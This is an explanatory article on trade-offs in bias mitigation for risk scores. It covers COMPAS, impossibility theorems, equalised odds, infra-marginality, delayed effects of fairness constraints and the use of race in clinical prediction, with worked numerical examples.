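# Trade-offs in bias mitigation: how equalising errors between groups can lower accuracy, hide relevant differences and move gains between subgroups

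## Risk scores, error rates and the methods used to equalise them

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a person has a condition, such as a malignant tumour, or will have a future outcome, such as a stroke or a new arrest. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat or screen, and courts in parts of the United States use them to help decide whom to release before trial. These tools make mistakes, which often affect groups unequally. A model may miss more of the sick people in one group than in another, or mark more of the harmless people in one group as dangerous. Bias mitigation is any change to the data, the training or the decisions that aims to narrow such gaps. There are hundreds of methods. Some lower the tool's overall accuracy, some hide differences between groups that should affect a patient's care, and some improve results for one part of a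 population but worsen them for another. Arithmetic partly determines how much of this is unavoidable, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### From a score to a decision

ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A surgeon still has to choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. Using the estimate to make that choice requires a decision threshold, which is the risk score at or above which the model flags a patient, here for the extensive operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use ADNEX as their worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, with the commonly recommended threshold of 10%. This threshold rests on a judgment about harm. Operating extensively at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for every cancer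 treated properly, which makes sense only if treating the cancer does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. Not everyone agrees with that judgment, and clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range of thresholds anywhere between 5% and 40%.

A validation study compared ADNEX's scores with the eventual diagnoses of 894 women. At the 10% threshold the results fall into four cells:

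| | Flagged (score of 10% or more) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumour | 414 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 434 |
| Benign tumour | 164 (false positives) | 296 (true negatives) | 460 |
| Total | 578 | 316 | 894 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case 434 of 894 women, or 49%. The rows of the table give the error rates. Of the 434 women with a malignant tumour, ADNEX flagged 414, a sensitivity of 95%, and missed 20, a false negative rate of 5%. Of the 460 women with a benign tumour, it flagged 164, a false positive rate of 36%, and did not flag 296, a specificity of 64%. The first column gives the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged women who had cancer, here 414 of 578, or 72%. The PPV groups women by the flag, which the surgeon has on the day of the decision, whereas the error rates group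 them by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet.

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more benign tumours; raising it does the reverse. Two other measures describe the score without needing a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX had 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. Of the people with a score of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. ADNEX did worse on calibration, since the women had 23% more malignant tumours than their scores implied. A model can do well on one measure and fail badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would not change the AUROC,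 because the patients would stay in the same order, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

Net benefit accounts for harms by subtracting the false positives, weighted by their relative harm (one ninth each at a 10% threshold), from the true positives and dividing the result by the number of people assessed. For ADNEX, that is (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Flagging every woman without a model would give 0.43, so the advantage at this threshold is much smaller than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.91.

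### The COMPAS dispute

Problems arise when someone compares these figures between two groups. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold people before trial.

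In 2016 ProPublica matched thousands of COMPAS scores from Broward County to later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as the outcome. Among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

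Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, recounts Northpointe's reply, which instead compared how often flagged defendants in each group had a new arrest. On ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants did, so a flag indicated roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest in both groups. A separate team of critics tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed. Its ranking of defendants was similarly mediocre for both groups. ProPublica measured concordance, which is closely related to the AUROC, at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants.

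The two sides reached opposite verdicts on the same people, and bad data does not explain the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) did find a mistake in how the newsroom built its file, which inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But the mistake distorts the PPV and barely affects the false positive and false negative rates. A stricter threshold does not remove the disparity either. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the dispute to vagueness about how each side was assessing fairness. They are right about that part, but clearer language would not have made the error rates equal. A few lines of algebra show that no imperfect tool with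 equal PPVs could have had equal error rates in Broward County.

### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR). The PPV then fixes how many false positives come with each true one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV; at a PPV of 60%, every three true positives bring two false ones. Multiply the two expressions to get the number of false positives, divide by the N × (1 − p) people who do not have the outcome, and the result is Chouldechova's identity:

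FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%. The tool flags 350 of the 500 people with the outcome and about 233 of the 500 without it, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 210 of the 300 people with the outcome and 140 of the 700 without it, a false positive rate of 20%. Although the PPV and false negative rate are the same in both groups, a person without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. The higher base rate there produces more true positives, which at the same PPV means more false positives, and these fall among fewer people without the outcome.

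In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova describes three options for a county. It could keep the PPVs equal and equalise the false positive rates, but the tool would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. It could keep the PPVs equal and equalise the false negative rates, but the false positive rates would still differ. Or it could equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ. If both groups had the white error rates, the identity implies that a flag would have to be right about 70% of the time for Black defendants, against 59% for white defendants.

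Chouldechova thinks letting the PPVs differ may be best in at least some cases, and notes that even a small departure from equal PPVs allows a wide range of error rates. Perfect equality on every measure is impossible when base rates differ, but that does not show that gaps as wide as those in Broward County were necessary. If a flag added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who do not reoffend.

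Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no threshold. They set three conditions for a risk score. It should be calibrated within each group, people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without the outcome. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

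The proof starts from calibration, which means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let p be the group's base rate, y the average score of people with the outcome, and x the average score of people without it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p. If y is 0.7, x has to be 0.30 at a base rate of 50% and about 0.13 at a base rate of 30%. Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and the same y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

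Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody predicts cancer or crime perfectly, and although equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, the only solution they guarantee is to give everybody the same score, which is useless to a doctor or a judge. A more informative score may still fail to meet the conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities to people, so it would still apply if a human expert replaced the software.

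All this assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. The Broward data record arrests, not offences, and Chouldechova cites federal statistics showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, some of the difference in base rates is label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome measures the real one differently across groups. The algebra would still hold, but its inputs would be wrong.

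### Where bias mitigation acts

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts 341 publications on mitigation by the stage at which the method intervenes. Of these, 123 describe methods that change the training data, 212 methods that change the training itself and 56 methods that adjust a finished model or its decisions, with some publications in more than one group. The distribution is similar in medicine. Of 267 clinical papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, 66% used methods that intervene during training, 36% methods that change the data and 12% methods applied after training.

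The simplest method is to delete group membership from the model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. It often works poorly because other inputs carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these redundant encodings. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, built an artificial example in which the outcome depends on a hidden trait that is higher, on average, in one group. The model has two inputs, a noisy measurement of the trait and the group. After ordinary training, the model gave positive weight to both. Deleting the group would leave the measurement, which itself tracks the group, so average scores would still differ. To make the scores independent of group (a goal called demographic parity), the model had to keep group as an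 input and give it a negative weight, which cancelled out the group's influence on the measurement. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, lists both excluding protected variables such as race and including them as mitigation strategies.

Reweighing, a standard method that changes the training data, gives each record a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome, chosen so that the weighted data show no link between the two. Suppose each of two groups has 500 records, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The overall base rate is 40%, so if group and outcome were unlinked, each group would have 200 people with the outcome. The first group has 250, so each gets a weight of 200/250, or 0.8. The second has 150, so each gets 1.33. People without the outcome get 1.2 in the first group and 0.86 in the second. The model then learns from data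 in which both groups have the same base rate. This corrects the original difference if it came from bad records, but if the difference was real, the scores will tend to be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Resampling has the same aim, but works by dropping records, duplicating them or generating synthetic ones. Relabelling goes further and switches the recorded outcomes of some people near the borderline. None of these methods directly controls the finished model's errors or decisions, and the results can still miss fairness benchmarks. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a reweighted model with 88% accuracy and the most balanced fairness profile of those compared. The model's disparate impact score, the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, was 0.52, below the usual benchmark of 0.8.

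Methods that act during training change what the model optimises. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. A penalty method minimises prediction error plus λ times the gap between groups, where λ is a number the developer chooses. When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. A larger λ allows a greater increase in error for the same reduction in the gap. A constraint method instead minimises prediction error while keeping the gap within a set limit.

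Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, the adversary, trained to predict a person's group from the first model's prediction. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, each training step updates the first model to improve its predictions, removes any part of that update that would help the adversary, and adds a term that hinders it. When the aim is equal error rates, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the first model is penalised only for revealing information about the group beyond what the outcome already reveals. On census income data, this brought the error rates of two groups to within about one percentage point of each other with little loss of accuracy. The theoretical guarantee holds only if both models converge, which Zhang and colleagues concede is hard to ensure in practice.

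Methods at the decision stage leave the model unchanged and adjust who gets flagged. The standard reference is Hardt and colleagues, who define equalised odds as having the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. They also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal sensitivity and can be met with a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds may not be enough for equalised odds. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a sensitivity, and moving the threshold traces these pairs out as a curve. Two groups can share a pair only where their curves cross, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. The solution is to use two thresholds for a group, flagging everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and people in between at random with a fixed probability. This makes the points beneath the curve achievable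 too.

Randomising some of the decisions based on a score can lower its sensitivity at a given false positive rate, but cannot raise it. At any given false positive rate, equalised odds can therefore do no better than the score does in the group it predicts worst. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 20% the sensitivity is 80% in group A and 65% in group B. Equalised odds at that rate means 65% in both, so doctors miss an additional 15 of every 100 sick people in group A and nobody in group B benefits, which philosophers call levelling down. Hardt and colleagues see a merit in moving the burden of poor prediction from the badly served group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about that group. The argument is persuasive for a bank, which loses money on every bad lending decision and was their test case. A hospital is different, because the patients in group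 A are the first to be harmed.

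## Why equal error rates cost accuracy when groups differ in risk

Equalised odds can lower accuracy when a score predicts one group better than the other. It can also do so when the score predicts both groups equally well, because risk can be distributed differently within each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* for judges deciding whom to jail before trial. The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no decision that depends on risk, such as whom to call in for a scan.

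### The best rule with and without a constraint

Let p be a person's probability of having the outcome, given everything the model takes as input. Let d be 1 if a rule flags that person and 0 if it does not. Let c be the cost of flagging someone, in units of the benefit of flagging someone who has the outcome. If preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people, c is 0.25. The utility of the rule is then

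E[d × (p − c)]

where E stands for the average over everyone assessed. Each flagged person contributes p − c, which is positive when the person's risk exceeds c and negative when it falls short, and everyone else contributes nothing. The best rule therefore flags everyone with a risk of at least c and nobody below it. Group membership matters only through p. For a threshold of c, this utility is simply the net benefit multiplied by 1 − c, so the two measures rank rules in the same order.

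Suppose a court requires some form of equality between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered three forms: detaining the same share of each group (demographic parity), detaining the same share of each group among people with similar numbers of prior convictions, and having the same false positive rate in each group. They proved that the best rule under each constraint still detains people whose risk is above a threshold, but the threshold now depends on the group.

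If demographic parity requires a court to detain 30% of each of two groups, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each. The risk cut-offs for the two groups will then be the same only by coincidence.

The argument takes more steps for equal false positive rates. A rule can meet this constraint and still, within one group, detain some people who are less risky than others it releases. Replacing a few of those detainees with the same number of the riskier people lowers the group's false positive rate, because the people released are more likely to be harmless than the people detained in their place. The court can then detain more people until the rate is back where it started. It now holds more people than before but the same number of harmless ones, so the net increase consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime. Any rule can be improved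 in this way until, within each group, it detains everyone above a risk threshold and releases everyone below it.

When the thresholds differ between groups, the court releases some people in one group while detaining less risky people in the other. Swapping them would prevent more crime with the same number of people in jail, but it would break the constraint. If the number of people detained is fixed, the constraint increases expected crime by the number of swaps it rules out, multiplied by the average difference in risk between the two people in each swap.

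### A worked example

Suppose a screening programme has 700 places for two groups of 1,000 people each. A well-calibrated score assigns each person one of three levels of disease risk.

| | 10% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 300 | 200 | 26% |
| Group B | 800 | 150 | 50 | 15.5% |

A single threshold of 30% fills the 700 places exactly and finds 285 of the 415 cases. The false positive rate is 39% in group A (290 of 740 healthy people) and 15% in group B (125 of 845). To equalise the rates without adding places, the programme has to take places from people at 30% risk in group A and give them to people at 10% risk in group B. Each exchange removes 0.7 false positives from group A and adds 0.9 to group B. After about 121 exchanges, both rates are 28%.

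| | One threshold: A | One threshold: B | Equal false positive rates: A | Equal false positive rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 200 | 379 | 321 |
| Cases found | 210 | 75 | 174 | 87 |
| False positive rate | 39% | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 48% | 67% | 56% |
| PPV | 42% | 38% | 46% | 27% |

Every exchange costs 0.2 of a case on average, the difference between 30% and 10%, so the programme finds 24 fewer cases overall. Group A loses 36 and group B gains 12. Since the number of places is fixed, there are also 24 more false positives, and overall accuracy drops from 73% to 70%. (With only three levels of risk, the programme would have to draw lots among people at the same level. A finer score would avoid most of that.)

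Exchanging places finds more cases in group B, but both groups are worse off once the burden of scans is counted. Suppose finding one case is worth the burden of four scans, so that c is 0.25. Group A loses 0.05 in utility when someone at 30% risk loses a place, and group B loses 0.15 when someone at 10% risk gains one. Over 121 exchanges, group A loses the equivalent of 6 cases and group B loses the equivalent of 18. Group B loses more because its extra scans go to people who on average are better off without one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes the same point about detention. If most violence happens within communities, a community is harmed both when its low-risk members are jailed and when its dangerous members are released, so moving its threshold away from the best value in either direction leaves it worse off.

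Equalised odds also requires equal sensitivities, but these are still 67% in group A and 56% in group B. Closing that gap at the same false positive rate would mean missing about 27 more cases in group A, with no benefit to group B.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a lower limit on the error of any decision that meets equalised odds when base rates differ. The share of a group that such a decision flags is FPR + base rate × (sensitivity − FPR). The flagged shares of two groups therefore differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (sensitivity − FPR), which means that a small difference in flagged shares implies a decision that barely separates the sick from the healthy. With p now standing for the overall base rate, the limit is

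error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in flagged shares / gap in base rates)

In the example, the overall base rate is about 21% and the group base rates differ by 10.5 points. Under equalised odds, if the flagged shares differ by 3 points, at least 15% of all decisions will be wrong. If the programme must also flag equal shares of both groups (demographic parity), the minimum rises to 21%, the same error rate as screening nobody. The real error rate will usually be well above the minimum. When base rates differ, predictions that satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity are not useful.

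### Infra-marginality

The gap between 39% and 15% arose even though the programme applied the same standard to everyone. Economists who study discrimination in police searches call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a rule applies one standard to everyone depends on how it treats marginal people, meaning those right at the threshold. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so two groups can face the same threshold and still have very different error rates.

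Applying the same risk threshold to two groups can produce different error rates even when their base rates are equal. For example, a third group with 680 people at 10% risk and 320 at 60% has a base rate of 26%, the same as group A's. Flagging everyone at 30% or above produces 128 false positives among its 740 healthy people, a rate of 17% against group A's 39%. Group A's rate is higher because many of its members are in the middle of the scale, where a flag is wrong seven times out of ten, while the third group has no one in that range. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed the same effect with two simulated populations of equal average risk. Equal error rates can therefore conflict with accuracy even when base rates are equal, whereas the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved disappears in that case.

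A high false positive rate is poor evidence of bad data, which weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalised odds encourages better data collection. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending in Broward County, the AUROC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rate fell because fewer people scored above the threshold. By the time it matched the rate for white defendants, the AUROC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A developer required to equalise only the false positive rate could therefore comply by discarding information.

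The false positive rate also depends on who enters the data. If 500 more people at 10% risk joined group A, nobody already in it would be treated differently, but the rate would fall from 39% to 24% because it is divided by the number of healthy people, which would grow. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case in which police start arresting Black people for minor drug offences and courts release them as low-risk. This lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants even though the policy harms Black communities.

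*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring the problem as the share of people whose decision would change if a single threshold were applied to everyone's true risk. In the screening example, that is 242 of 2,000 people, or 12%. On data about income and medical spending, the researchers found that putting more weight on group fairness during training raised this share. This result comes close to restating the theorem. Nobody knows a person's true risk, so the researchers approximated it with a model that used every available input.

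### The estimate from Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how large this loss is in practice. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward County records that ProPublica used in its dispute with the maker of COMPAS, and trained a model to predict arrest for a violent offence within two years. The model did not use race, and adding race did not improve it. Its AUROC was 0.75, slightly better than the COMPAS violence score's 0.73. They looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

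| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Both columns compare each constrained rule with the best single threshold. "Low risk" describes people whom the single threshold would have released. With equal false positive rates, 14% of detainees would be low risk, or about 140 people in a population the size of the sample. They would be jailed while an equal number of riskier defendants were released.

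The single threshold also harms people, though different ones. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who had no arrest for a violent offence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Infra-marginality explains how such a gap can arise without a double standard, but a Black defendant with no such arrest would still have been more than twice as likely to go to jail as a white defendant with none.

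### What the calculation takes for granted

The theorem applies to true probabilities, but a court has only estimates. Label bias in arrest records would distort those estimates, and no choice of threshold could correct them. This is less of a concern for violent offences, which the Broward analysis used.

Estimates can also mislead when the records are accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a court that detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more, in a place where Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The court's tool uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20% without using those records. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court never detains a white defendant. A single threshold guarantees equal treatment only if the score uses the available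 information about each group equally well. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had rigged a score this way, but they note that carelessness could have the same effect.

The calculation also uses one value of c for everybody. Jailing a parent who is a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone who lives alone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detention might, hypothetically, do more harm to society when the defendant is Black. If c were 0.4 instead of 0.25 for group A, nobody in that group at 30% risk should be flagged, and the best false positive rates would be 11% in group A and 15% in group B. These rates are much closer together than 39% and 15%, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. Differences in harm can justify different thresholds for different groups, but they give no reason to choose the thresholds that equalise error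 rates.

### Effects after the decision

The utility in the theorem covers only immediate consequences. Decisions also change people, and a rule that seems to lower utility today may look better or worse once those changes are counted. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. They measured the change in a group's average score after one round of loans.

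If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above 67%. A bank that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only when that chance is above 83%. Applicants between 67% and 83% would therefore benefit from loans that the bank refuses to make. A fairness constraint that lowers a disadvantaged group's threshold into this range helps the group. If the constraint lowers the threshold much further, the losses from defaults outweigh the gains. Borrowers with a 50% chance of repayment lose 37.5 points on average.

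Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each cause improvement, stagnation or decline in the group they aim to protect. In their model, a bank that only maximises profit cannot cause a decline, as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also benefits the borrower on average. They also found that fairness constraints are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, because the extra lending then partly corrects for that underestimate.

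Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy would also be better for the lender. They simulated 500,000 applicants from American credit data and compared policies that gave fairness different weights, from 0 to 1. One version of fairness aimed to lower the rejection rate of the worse-off group. With the 75-point gain and 150-point loss, for every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and better for one of them. At a weight of about 0.19, the credit score cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. The other version aimed to equalise the two groups' rejection rates, which it did partly by rejecting more white applicants. Under that version, the lender did best by giving fairness no weight.

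So the form of the constraint matters a great deal, and the lender's gain depends on assumptions about how loans affect borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about using accuracy as a yardstick. In a variant where scores could fall after a default but never rise, giving some weight to fairness made the lender's later decisions more accurate. This happened because the new borrowers defaulted, which lowered their scores and let the lender correctly reject more of them.

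These results don't apply directly to jails, where a flag harms the person instead of getting them a loan, but delayed effects could change the Broward estimate too. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, cites research which found that pretrial detention reduces a defendant's crimes in the short term and increases them later, with no net effect. If that holds in general, detention would only have delayed some of the extra crime in the Broward table. In the extreme case where detention prevents no crime overall, no risk is high enough to justify it, and the best rule is to detain nobody.

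Green's main objection is that even a perfect predictor, which would satisfy equalised odds, would detain more Black defendants wherever past discrimination has left Black communities with more crime. (In the screening example, perfect prediction would flag 26% of group A and 15.5% of group B.) Green uses "formal fairness" for judging a decision procedure in isolation, for example by equalised odds, and "substantive fairness" for reducing both the disparities that people bring to the decision and the harm that follows from being judged high-risk. One way to reduce that harm is to stop detaining people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, which several jurisdictions have done without seeing more reoffending.

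None of this disproves the theorem. Green rejects the calculation's assumption that a court must choose between release and jail. The two sides disagree less on this point than it seems, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest supervision in the community as a way to make errors less harmful. Their 7% figure is best read as the loss from equalising false positive rates when a court can only release or jail people and counts only what happens in the next two years.

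### Why some studies find almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases with limited resources. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to visit every apartment building each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one state most likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data on school fundraising appeals and was a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 that were likely to fail.

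Without correction, the models' sensitivity differed widely between groups. In Kansas it was at least 40% higher for white people than for Black people, and in some periods twice as high. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to equalise sensitivity while keeping the number of places fixed, then tested the thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and the PPV changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

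Rodolfa and colleagues equalised sensitivity rather than false positive rates, but that choice alone does not explain the difference from Broward, because equalising sensitivity does not inherently preserve more accuracy. In the screening example, bringing both groups to 60% sensitivity takes 180 exchanges and loses 36 cases instead of 24.

Scarcity is a better explanation, and Rodolfa and colleagues propose it themselves. If the screening programme is cut from 700 places to 125, all the places go to people at 60% risk, of whom there are 250. Choosing among them by lot gives about 100 places to group A and 25 to group B, for sensitivities of 23% and 10%. Giving 78 places to group A and 47 to group B brings both sensitivities to 18%. The programme still finds as many cases, because each person who gains a place has the same risk as the person who loses it. Real scores vary more, but a programme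 that can reach only a few of the people in need will often have many candidates of nearly equal risk on both sides of its cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues also suggest that the thresholds did not have to move far because their models predicted about equally well in each group. They present both explanations as hypotheses, and expect larger losses of accuracy where places are less scarce or where the quality of prediction differs more between groups.

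Some of the disagreement also comes from measuring the loss in different units. In the original example, equalising false positive rates lowers the PPV by 3.5 points and accuracy by 2.4 points, and increases the number of missed cases by 19%. Rodolfa and colleagues reported a figure like the drop in PPV, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported one like the percentage increase in missed cases. A reader who compares "less than one point" with "7%" will therefore overestimate the difference between the findings.

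How much of the gap a method tries to close matters as well. Near the best threshold, the first people to change places have almost the same risk, so exchanging them costs very little. Moving the thresholds twice as far changes the decision for about twice as many people, and their risks lie on average twice as far apart, so the cost roughly quadruples. The gap in error rates shrinks only in proportion to the move. Closing half of it should therefore cost about a quarter as much as closing all of it. (The screening example hides this because everyone it exchanges is exactly 20 points apart.)

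Recent comparisons fit this pattern. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports that on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, accuracy held fairly steady under mild fairness penalties and dropped visibly under strong ones. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a new method cut the gap in error rates on COMPAS data from 24 points to 13, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. Two other methods in the same comparison lost eight or nine points of accuracy and still left a gap of about 20 points, so most of their accuracy loss was avoidable.

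The type of model can matter just as much. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers demographic parity rather than equal error rates. In one of its evaluations, adjusting the finished models removed about 96% of the gap between groups in the share flagged, whatever the type of model. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for a random forest. Part of these losses came from changing what the decisions were optimised for. The loss was at most 3.5 points on COMPAS and between 7 and 13 on a survey of medical spending.

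None of these studies repeats the Broward calculation, which measured crime, not accuracy. The most direct challenge to a general trade-off comes from research on property tax. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million home sales in 2,844 of the 3,007 counties in the United States. Local assessors tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low, so the owners of cheap homes pay more than their share of the tax. When Smith and colleagues gave simulated assessment models more information about each property, accuracy usually improved, and when it did, fairness also improved in more than 99% of cases. The two improve together because a model with little information pulls every estimate towards the average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

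Fairness there means taxing each home in proportion to its value, so it is tied to accuracy much more closely than equal error rates are. The two studies also use different baselines. Smith and colleagues started from what assessors do now, which falls well short of the best available model. For the Broward figures, Corbett-Davies and colleagues started from the best single threshold on a newly trained score, so any constraint could only make the results worse. A county that adopted a better model and equal false positive rates together might still improve on its current practice in both safety and equality, although it would prevent less crime than if it had adopted the model alone.

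## What is lost when a model ignores a relevant group difference

A single threshold finds the most cases only if the scores are correct within each group. If the developer leaves out a characteristic that predicts the outcome, the scores tend to be too high for some groups and too low for others. Race did not improve the Broward County model's predictions of violent reoffending, so omitting it did not make them less accurate. In other settings, leaving out a predictive characteristic changes who gets medical care and who goes to jail.

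### Averaging by omission

Take 10,000 people of the same age and the same body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Group A has 7,500 of them, and 1.0% of group A has diabetes. Group B has the other 2,500, and 2.2% of group B has it. That makes 75 cases in group A and 55 in group B. A model that knows only age and BMI cannot tell the groups apart, so the best it can do is give all 10,000 people a risk of 1.3%. For people who are alike in every other input:

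risk without group = (share in A × risk in A) + (share in B × risk in B)

This score is calibrated for the population as a whole, because 1.3% of the 10,000 people have diabetes. But it is 0.3 percentage points too high for group A and 0.9 points too low for group B. The error is three times as large for group B because group A makes up three quarters of the population. For the same reason, a small minority usually gets worse estimates than the majority.

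The formula uses each group's share among people with the same age and BMI, so the shares vary between patients. If half of all thin patients belonged to group B, thin patients would get a score of 1.6%, which would be off by 0.6 points for both groups. If the inputs revealed a patient's group almost completely, the error would be very small, but leaving out the group would also have little effect.

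Whether the error harms anyone depends on the decisions that follow. Suppose that finding one case of diabetes is worth the burden of 70 screens, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. A model that ignores group gives everyone a risk of 1.3%, so nobody gets screened. A doctor who knows each patient's group would screen group B, whose risk is 2.2%. The gain, measured in screens, is 70 × 0.022 − 1 = 0.54 per member of group B, or 0.135 per person across all 10,000 people.

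Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, proved that the gain from including a characteristic always equals the share of patients whose best treatment changes (here 25%) times the average benefit of the change to them (here 0.54). The gain cannot be negative, because a doctor who knows a patient's group can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it. But it can be zero. If group B's risk were 1.4%, nobody in either group would need a screen, so the more accurate scores would not help anyone.

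Manski and colleagues conclude that patients of every race do at least as well when doctors use race along with everything else they know. This claim is about the average patient in each group, and it assumes that the doctor knows the correct probabilities, the recorded outcome matches the real one, one patient's care doesn't affect another's, and the only goal is patients' total health. Most objections to using race reject at least one of these assumptions.

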